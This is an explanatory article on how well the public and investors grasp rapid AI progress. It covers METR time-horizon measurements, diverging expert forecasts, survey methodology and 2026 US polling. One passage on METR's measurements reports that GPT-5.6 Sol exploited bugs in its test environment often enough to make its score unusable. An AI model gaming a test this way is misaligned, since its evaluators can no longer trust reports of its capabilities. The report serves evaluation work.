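# Public and investor awareness of what rapid AI progress means for society

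## What public and investor awareness of AI progress means

Public and investor awareness of AI progress is how well people outside the field, and investors in it, understand how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving and what could follow. AI refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing software. Since OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have released stronger general-purpose systems every few months. People who study the technology disagree about where this leads, and the consequences they discuss range from lost office jobs to human extinction. Researchers gauge public awareness mainly through surveys and investor awareness mainly through share and bond prices.

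Many people who work on the dangers of AI believe that the public and investors badly underestimate what is coming. Others think that both groups have accepted exaggerated claims. Both views are hard to test as stated, because "aware" can mean at least five things and because an estimate can be judged too low or too high only against a benchmark.

### Five things that pass for awareness

A person can have heard of AI and know nothing more about it. For example, a retired bus driver who recognises the name ChatGPT from the news but has never opened it would correctly count as aware in a survey of whether people have heard of AI. His answer wouldn't show what else he knows about it.

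Knowing how fast AI improves takes more effort, which some investors make. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), Wall Street investors have pored over a single chart of AI progress for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. The chart comes from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Such an investor may follow the pace closely without having any opinion on whether AI could kill anyone.

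Knowing of a particular risk is another kind of awareness, and it does not require worrying about that risk. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania is well acquainted with the claim that AI will destroy the world, but he regards AI as a normal technology and prefers to look at market indicators. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, knows the same claim and does worry. He called himself "scared, sad, and angry" in a statement that Mother Jones reprinted in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

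Acting on a risk means giving something up. Jacob Coxon quit his research job at Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported at the time. By November he had pledged to donate his equity, Zvi noted in *AI #195*. Many people who share his worry stay in their jobs.

In the strict sense, awareness means knowing that a possible consequence exists, whether or not one worries about it, and concern means saying, when asked, that one worries. Not everyone moves through the five states in order. Someone may fear AI because of a film without knowing what current systems can do, and someone else may know the extinction argument well but believe that progress has stalled.

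Two terms for the gravest consequences also need defining. Transformative AI is AI that changes economic growth or human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for better or worse. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Even specialists blur the distinction between extinction and loss of control. In November 2026 Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, wrote that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In the discussion that Zvi collected in *Quickly, There's No Time*, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for everyone dying, and others for a gradual loss of influence.

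### Underestimating, compared with what?

Anyone who says that the public underestimates AI is comparing public opinion with an estimate they consider more accurate. That estimate can come from tests of current systems, specialists' forecasts, or what eventually happens.

Tests of today's AI systems can refute a false claim about the present, such as a claim in 2026 that no AI can write a working computer program, but they can't refute a forecast. If someone predicts that AI will not be able to do most office work before 2040, some specialists would call that view dangerously complacent, and others would agree with it. People will find out who is right around 2040, which is too late for anyone who has to vote, invest or choose a career now.

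Judging forecasts by outcomes has other drawbacks. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 20% chance, that alone doesn't make the forecast wrong. Only a long record across many questions shows whether the events someone rates at 20% happen about one time in five. The method also fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

### The measured pace, and where the measuring stops

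METR's chart measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave AI models the same tasks. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers could work out the length at which a given model succeeds half the time. For example, a person needs about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) and about four hours to train a robust image model.

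The 50% horizon has grown enormously. The values in the first five rows come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which collected them in April. The last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the original ChatGPT) | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
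| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one every four to five months. Ziegler and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for the years since 2019, and suspected that the trend had sped up in 2024. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland). The horizon would roughly triple in a year if it doubled every seven months, and grow eightfold if it doubled every four.

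As METR (2026) explained in a note on the method's limits, a 12-hour horizon means that a system can replace 12 hours of continuous human labour with a 50% success rate, not that it works alone for 12 hours. It usually takes far less time than a person would. The note also stressed that the error bars are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. For Claude Mythos Preview, it is at least 16 hours at 50% but 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

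METR's measurement no longer works properly for the most capable models. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, but only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours long or more, so it could give little more than a lower limit for Mythos Preview. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment so often that the result depended on how the testers scored the cheating. The estimates ran from 11.3 hours to over 270, and METR did not endorse any of them. The highest value on that suite that is more than a lower limit is therefore 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, and its range is very wide.

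On November 20, 2026, METR published a revised measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

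How much of this carries over to ordinary work is in dispute. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use by their own staff. He finds that, at 80% success, the systems handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusted the figure upward) and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from the benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's timings come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster, but that still leaves a factor of three or four. People who think AI is unreliable at long, messy jobs may therefore be right, although it is wrong to think it cannot write software at all.

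### How far specialists disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, alongside "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). As Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports, the median expert (the one in the middle when all answers stand in order) named the year 2050. That figure has conditions attached:

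- The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it.
- It must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.
- More than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.
- The year 2050 applies only if this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

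The last condition is easy to overlook. The experts' conditional forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% (a rough step, since these are medians of separate answers) gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A footnote to the same post gives a more demanding definition of the milestone, beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, so it is somewhat unclear what the 2050 date refers to.

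Kokotajlo's group has very different expectations. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with this system would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

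One group of specialists gives roughly even odds of such a system within 14 months, while the median forecaster in another gives about a one-in-five chance of something comparable within 13 years. Different definitions do not fully explain this gap. The AI Futures Project requires a more skilled system, though the Institute adds conditions on price and agreement that could delay its date.

Timing accounts for some of it, because the Institute's survey closed six months before the evidence that most influenced Lifland and his colleagues. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on November 5 that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research. If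 AI is already helping to build better AI faster, each advance brings the next one closer, and forecasts that assume a steady pace will be too slow. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80% estimate.

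People who take the danger seriously also disagree with each other. Zvi, a newsletter writer who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher that year at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mother Jones described the most alarmed predictions as outliers that rest on contested premises. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts on the Institute's panel accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half, so someone who knew which expert to trust would still be quite unsure.

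Forecasts of AI progress so far appear to have erred in both directions. The median expert on the panel expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and Mythos Preview came within 20 minutes of that before the survey had closed, which suggests the panel underestimated progress. The speed of progress also surprised the AI Futures Project. Under its most aggressive model, the acceleration the group inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance of happening. But Naam calculates that the group's original 2025 scenario overstated the length of real-world tasks by a factor of more than 100.

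Experts disagree about when general AI will arrive, so there is no single expert view to compare survey answers with. A respondent who expects it in 2050 agrees with the median of one panel but expects it more than 20 years later than the AI Futures Project does. Anyone who claims that people underestimate AI needs to say which experts they are relying on and when those experts made their forecast.

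### Why investors are a separate case

Investors pay for AI development. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, and more people could help fund the work once Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market on November 19, 2026. If investors came to expect disappointment or disaster, they could slow the work by withholding money, which a worried member of the public cannot do directly.

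Investors' beliefs also affect prices. Investors lose money if they misjudge the future of a chip maker, so they have more reason than survey respondents to be accurate. But a price reveals little about what any one investor thinks. An index fund buys shares of AI companies because they are in the index, and its managers need not have any view of AI. An investor who chooses the same shares deliberately may expect large profits and never have considered human extinction, or may have considered it and bought anyway.

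## How surveys measure awareness of AI risk

Unlike share prices, surveys record individual people's answers. But a published percentage also depends on who took part, how the pollster worded the question, which answers people could choose and how the answers were counted. One small American series has most of these problems.

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, began asking US adults to list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The group counts anyone who mentions AI or a similar term as aware. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" doesn't. The question is unprompted because respondents have to bring up AI themselves, whereas a prompted question mentions it first.

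| Round | Share naming AI | 95% margin from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | about 3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | 3.4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 4.8 points |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 5.4 points |

Existential Risk Observatory now gives its sample size as 300, but its early rounds had a different design. Its *AI X-risk in the news* bases the 2023 figure on 350 people in seven groups of 50, who answered the question before seeing a news item about AI. The first round covered a total of 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, according to the group's *Paper Summary*.

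### How much of the rise could be chance

For a random sample, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of people who give a certain answer and n is the number of people asked. With p = 0.34 and n = 300 the margin is 0.054, or 5.4 points, which gives a range from about 29% to 39%. The 95% describes the method and not this one range, as Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, explain in their review of the survey literature for the Centre for the Governance of AI. If researchers drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share.

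A change between two rounds is less certain than either figure, because both contain error. For the rise from 24% to 34%, the two margins of error, 4.8 and 5.4 points, combine to √(4.8² + 5.4²), or about 7.2 points. The 95% interval for the rise runs from about 3 to about 17 points. The increase means that about 30 more people out of 300 wrote down AI.

By the same calculation, the 3-point change from April 2023 to April 2024 has an interval that includes zero, so awareness may not have changed that year. The 19-point rise from April 2024 to summer 2026 has an interval from 12 to 26 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

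The Existential Risk Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years. The share rose by 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025, then by 10 points in about eight months. The difference is roughly 0.8 points a month, with an interval of about −0.3 to 1.9, so faster growth is plausible but not established.

### Who takes part

All these margins assume that every adult had the same chance of being in the sample, but the Observatory finds its respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer surveys for money. A commenter on the *Paper Summary* warned that Prolific's American members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Asking 30,000 Prolific members would have reduced the margin to about half a point, but it would not have reduced any bias from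 the panel.

A probability panel avoids much of this problem by inviting people at random, so that nobody can volunteer. The surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used such a panel, with 1,320 US adults in June and July. Random invitation still leaves gaps, since some groups accept more often. Annenberg therefore weighted the answers, counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily until the sample matched national figures on age, sex, race, education and region.

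Weighting makes a survey less precise. The formula above would give Annenberg a margin of 2.7 points for a share near 50%. Annenberg reports 3.48 points, because the weights multiply the variance by 1.67 (the "design effect"), which leaves the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 790. The Observatory doesn't report any weighting. If it had weighted its answers with the same design effect, the interval for the latest rise would run from about 1 point to 19.

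Weighting can also correct only for characteristics the pollster has measured. People who do paid tasks online probably come across AI more than most people of the same age, education and politics, and adjusting for those three traits would not remove the difference. Dreksler and colleagues found that among 112 studies with the relevant information, 43% used online samples without any quotas or adjustments, 39% made some effort to match the population, and only 18% used probability samples.

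It is harder to tell whether the panel raises or lowers the Observatory's number. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 Prolific members in Great Britain almost the same question and weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. Education made little difference to whether people named it, which is some evidence that an educated panel need not exaggerate awareness.

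Yet PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* gives the Observatory's figure for Britain as 19%, alongside 15% for the United States in April 2024. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap in one country within a few months. The weights and the coding rules may each explain part of it. A constant bias would cancel out when the Observatory compares its own rounds, so the trend is more reliable than the figure from any single round. This is true only if Prolific's membership doesn't change much and its members don't hear AI news sooner than everyone else.

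### What an unprompted answer misses

Researchers have to decide what each written reply means. Elsey and Moss had an AI model sort the replies into categories and then checked the results by hand. They counted "robots" as AI, as the Observatory does, but had a separate category for technology in general, which would probably have included answers such as "computers". Treating robots as AI seems reasonable. Dreksler and colleagues report that when Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans in 2018 which applications used "AI", "robots" or both, the choice of term made little difference. Vague replies are harder to classify. A person who writes "technology" may mean a superintelligent machine or a failed power grid, but under the Observatory's rule that person always counts as unaware.

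Some people don't answer surveys seriously. The Observatory admits that this happens in its surveys and that some answers contradict each other. According to Dreksler and colleagues, the Pew Research Center found that 4–7% of respondents in online opt-in polls gave bogus answers, which tended to be positive. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a political candidate Ipsos had made up. Careless respondents who tend to say yes inflate the results of questions that mention AI. In an open question, they are more likely to type something meaningless, which lowers the share of respondents who name AI.

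The limit of three answers matters more, because someone who knows that AI might cause extinction may leave it out if they consider nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid more likely. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The author agreed in principle but doubted that it made much difference, reasoning that few people have three other serious extinction worries.

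Elsey and Moss's data give some reason to doubt that reply. About 90% of their respondents gave three usable answers, and the most common were climate change (58%), nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Because the question asks for three answers, this doesn't prove that people worry about all of them, but it does show that other dangers easily fill the list. The Observatory's figure is therefore closer to a minimum for awareness. It can also rise without anyone learning anything about AI, for instance if memories of COVID-19 fade and fewer people name pandemics. Elsey and Moss found that voters for Reform, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI. These voters seldom named climate change, and Elsey and Moss suspected that this left them more room for other answers.

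### What changes when the question names AI

When a survey lists possible threats, respondents don't have to think of AI themselves. YouGov asked Britons to choose the top threats to human survival from a list, and the share choosing AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023. The 2023 figure is nearly twice the 9% that Elsey and Moss found a year later with an open question. But only 38% chose climate change from YouGov's list, while 58% wrote it down in response to the open question. YouGov allowed up to three choices, but people seem to have made about two on average, which should have lowered the figures for every threat, including AI.

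Elsey and Moss offer two explanations for why AI went the other way. People may not think of extinction from AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may have already thought of it but feared looking silly, and its presence on a pollster's list makes it a respectable answer. Only under the first explanation would it be correct to conclude from the open question that people did not have AI in mind.

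Asking people whether they are concerned produces even higher numbers. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) discusses a US poll from spring 2023 in which 46% were concerned about AI causing human extinction. In April of that year, 12% of the Observatory's respondents named AI, unprompted, as one of the three most likely ways for humanity to end. Both numbers could be accurate, because it takes much less to be concerned about a danger when asked than to rank it in the top three.

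Some of the 46% may also reflect agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on whether chatbots show the same bias, cites an estimate that the effect in people is around 10%. A pollster can check for it with a split-sample experiment, which gives each random half of the respondents a different wording. If one half reads that AI could end humanity and the other half reads that it could not, agreement bias will raise agreement in both halves.

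Long lists of risks also let people call every danger serious, because they rate each one separately. Dreksler and colleagues warn that long surveys lead to hasty answers and that earlier questions influence later ones. For example, someone who has just rated the risk of AI-designed viruses may judge AI more harshly in the next question.

The choice of a single word can also change a result, and *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) gives "worry" versus "fear" as an example. "Likely" and "high risk" are especially hard to interpret in questions about rare disasters. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably call it unlikely, because it probably won't happen, or a high risk, because everyone would die.

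When a survey asks for a probability, the format of the answer can greatly change the result. A 2025 forum post whose title begins *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* describes a survey in which the Institute asked about the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they filled in the blank in "1 in X" and were given the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples.

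The first estimate is 750,000 times the second, a gap far too large to come from chance differences between the people who saw each version. The cause is less clear, because the second version both changed the format and added examples. A third version, with percentages and the same examples, would help to separate the two effects. Many respondents probably have no estimate in mind before they are asked. The Observatory also notes this. When asked for the probability of extinction, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk from AI.

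### Making issues compete

None of these questions measures salience, which is how high an issue ranks among a person's priorities. In the Observatory's question, respondents compare AI only with other possible causes of human extinction, so someone who lists AI first may still care far more about her rent.

Pollsters usually measure salience with an open question about the most important problem facing the country, or by letting people choose a few issues from a list. The open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it tends to give low figures for any issue that people don't think of first. A list picks up those issues, but the result depends on what the pollster put on it. If "jobs" and "AI" are both listed, a worker who fears that AI will replace her has to decide which one to tick. A stricter method makes people weigh problems against each other, for example by dividing a fixed budget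 among them, so that even someone who would rate everything "very important" has to choose.

### Why answers move between surveys

Annenberg's panel directly tests how firmly people hold their views, because the same 1,241 people answered in spring 2026 and again about four months later. Their answers on AI had correlations of between 0.55 and 0.66 across the two waves, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that spring answers did not help predict summer ones. The correlation was only 0.56 even for how much people had heard about AI. Some of them will have heard much more by summer, but part of the movement must come from people choosing differently between "a lot" and "a moderate amount".

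Dreksler and colleagues describe a theory from political science that would explain this. It holds that people often answer a survey question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind when they hear it, rather than reporting an opinion they already hold. Someone who has just read about a rogue AI agent will therefore answer differently from someone who has just used a chatbot to plan a holiday, and the same person's answer may change from week to week. Asking several questions on one topic and combining the answers removes some of this variation. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, which covers studies up to 2023, 65% of the measures relied on a single question.

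Survey totals can be useful even when individual answers are unstable, because random changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in Annenberg's spring survey and 76% in the summer. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, well beyond what chance would explain. Surveying the same people again also gives a more precise estimate of change. The interval for that rise was 7 to 17 points when Annenberg compared the two full samples, and 9 to 16 points when it tracked individuals.

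News that affects everyone at once doesn't average out across a survey's respondents. The Observatory suspects that the latest rise in its survey is partly due to faster AI progress and a summer of stories about rogue AI. If so, some of the 34% may have had AI in mind only because of that month's headlines. Repeating the survey in a quieter month would show how much of the rise lasts.

### From the answers to the headline

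Reporting can also distort survey results after the survey has closed. The Existential Risk Observatory put "24% of the US public" in the title of its post for December 2025, although the post calls the method rough and the number not very meaningful on its own. Its *AI X-risk in the news* describes the change from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178 percent. The growth was actually 78%, because 12.3 is 178% of 6.9.

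A correct summary of a survey can still mislead, depending on which results it includes. In a US survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. A writer could use the first figure to report that Americans typically see almost no danger, or the median to report that half of them put the chance at about 15% or higher.

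Survey results also depend on how pollsters treat people without an opinion. Only 11% of the survey questions in Dreksler and colleagues' database offered an "I don't know" option, so respondents were under pressure to give a view on most of the others. Annenberg includes unsure respondents in its totals. When it asked in the spring how AI would affect US competition with China, 43% expected a negative impact and 30% were not sure. If Annenberg had excluded the unsure respondents, the negative share would have been 61%.

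## What the public believes about AI, and what has changed its mind

In October 2026, 57% of US adults said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). They were evenly split on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Ipsos ran the poll for ABC and The Washington Post between October 9 and 13, and interviewed 2,545 people from a probability panel. The margin of error was 2 points, or 2.8 for questions that went to half the sample, according to the methods note in The Pulse of NH's reprint of the ABC story.

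| Possible effect of the growth of AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% see a high risk |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% see a high risk |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% see a high risk |
| More economic inequality | 54% see a high risk |
| Human extinction | 33% see a high risk |
| Easier everyday tasks | 34% see a big chance |
| US dominance in AI technology | 30% see a big chance |
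| More productive people | 20% see a big chance |
| Many new jobs | 13% see a big chance |

Fewer people chose extinction than any other danger, but 33% of Americans see a high risk of it, about as many as see a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier. The 33% may combine two answers, because UDN's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Chinese-language account of the poll, describes this group as rating the risk "high or very high".

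Other pollsters asked about extinction in weaker or stronger terms. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between May 29 and June 3 said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. About two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results are compatible, because people can worry about a danger, or call the risk high, without thinking it likely.

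### A majority, or two in five?

In other polls, far fewer people take a negative view of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were not sure or didn't answer. In June and July, 39% of the Annenberg panel expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next decade and 18% a positive one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. Annenberg also let people answer that good and bad would balance out, and about a third had chosen that answer in the spring.

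Nearly everyone in the ABC poll picked a side. The negative share was 18 points higher than in the other two polls, and the positive share was 24 to 31 points higher. This suggests that people with mixed feelings lean slightly towards "good" when they have to choose, although the three questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Mixed feelings are common. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones.

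### Slow it down, but don't stop

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said so, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

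Fewer people want to halt AI development than to slow it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The combined 77% is well above the 55% who told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be a good thing. But only 13% in that poll called it a bad thing, and almost a third gave no opinion.

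CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) helps explain why people stop short of supporting a halt to AI development. In the YouGov survey it reports, conducted among 2,051 adults between September 16 and 18, most people thought the United States has to develop AI to stay competitive, and has to do it faster than China. They also hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. But when Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

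The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS found the same order. A respondent who calls AI a threat to human survival may therefore be thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot rather than what specialists mean by losing control of AI.

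Different pollsters have found that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on the number of jobs available" in the country, and 65% said decrease, 18% increase and 17% no effect. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 70% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March survey expected fewer job opportunities and 7% expected more. Fewer people worried about their own work, with 30% in the same survey fearing that AI would make their jobs obsolete (GovTech, *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, 2026).

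### Who people trust to handle it

Most Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had not much trust in them or none at all, and 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

The public has no more confidence in the government than in AI companies. In a Pew Research Center survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. The parties were roughly tied in April, but the Democrats' lead may come from a general swing towards them before the midterm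 elections.

Most people still want rules for AI. In the ABC poll, two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate it, including 54% of Republicans. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Many Americans appear to support AI regulation while doubting that it will be enforced.

They disagree about who should enforce it. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, people put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies ahead of the companies. The industry's narrow lead in the Fox poll may exist only because Fox offered voters several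 kinds of politician and one alternative.

### Experts and other countries

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. In April 2025 Pew published a comparison of the views of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, but only 17% of the public did. The gap was wider for AI's effect on how people do their jobs, which 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected to be positive. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* highlights this 50-point gap, but it uses Pew's figures, so it isn't a second measurement.

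Pew's comparison can't show that people would like AI more if they understood it better. People who speak at AI conferences mostly earn their living from the technology and are likely to benefit from its growth. They know more than a bookkeeper about how a language model works, but not necessarily more about what will happen to bookkeepers. Pew also questioned both groups in 2024, before AI systems could do much work on their own. Majorities of both groups worried more that government regulation of AI would be too loose than that it would go too far.

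Americans are also more concerned about AI than people in most other countries. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. In the United States 50% were more concerned, one of the highest shares in the survey, compared with 16% in South Korea. American polls are therefore a poor guide to world opinion, though most of the frequent polling on AI is done in the United States.

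### Attitudes improved before they got worse

Measuring how opinion has changed requires comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster. Otherwise, the difference between ABC's 57% and Annenberg's 39% would look like a steep drop in a few months.

Bentley University and Gallup have asked Americans about AI every year since 2023. The share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, but Gallup (2026) reports that Americans then "cooled toward the technology". The change was largest among young adults, who became more sceptical about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs.

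Other repeated questions narrow down when opinion soured.

| Question | First reading | Later readings |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (GovTech, from Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| AI will make my own job obsolete (GovTech, from Quinnipiac) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
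| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| AI has a negative impact on society (The Straits Times, from Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

The 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's first question is far too large to be chance, which would seldom move results from samples this size by more than about 5 points. The whole rise had happened by March 2026. The three changes since then are 2 or 3 points each and could all be noise. Demand for regulation also barely changed. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 in its first wave, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the summer, 68% said so.

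Doubts about the federal government's ability to regulate AI date back to at least 2023. In Fox News polls, 39% of voters were confident in that ability in 2023 and 36% were in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Worried, but voting on other things

Few people put AI at the top of their concerns. In the survey that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and didn't choose AI, so more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction gave priority to something else. About 4% of voters chose AI without thinking extinction likely, and they may have been worried about AI's effects on work, children or electricity.

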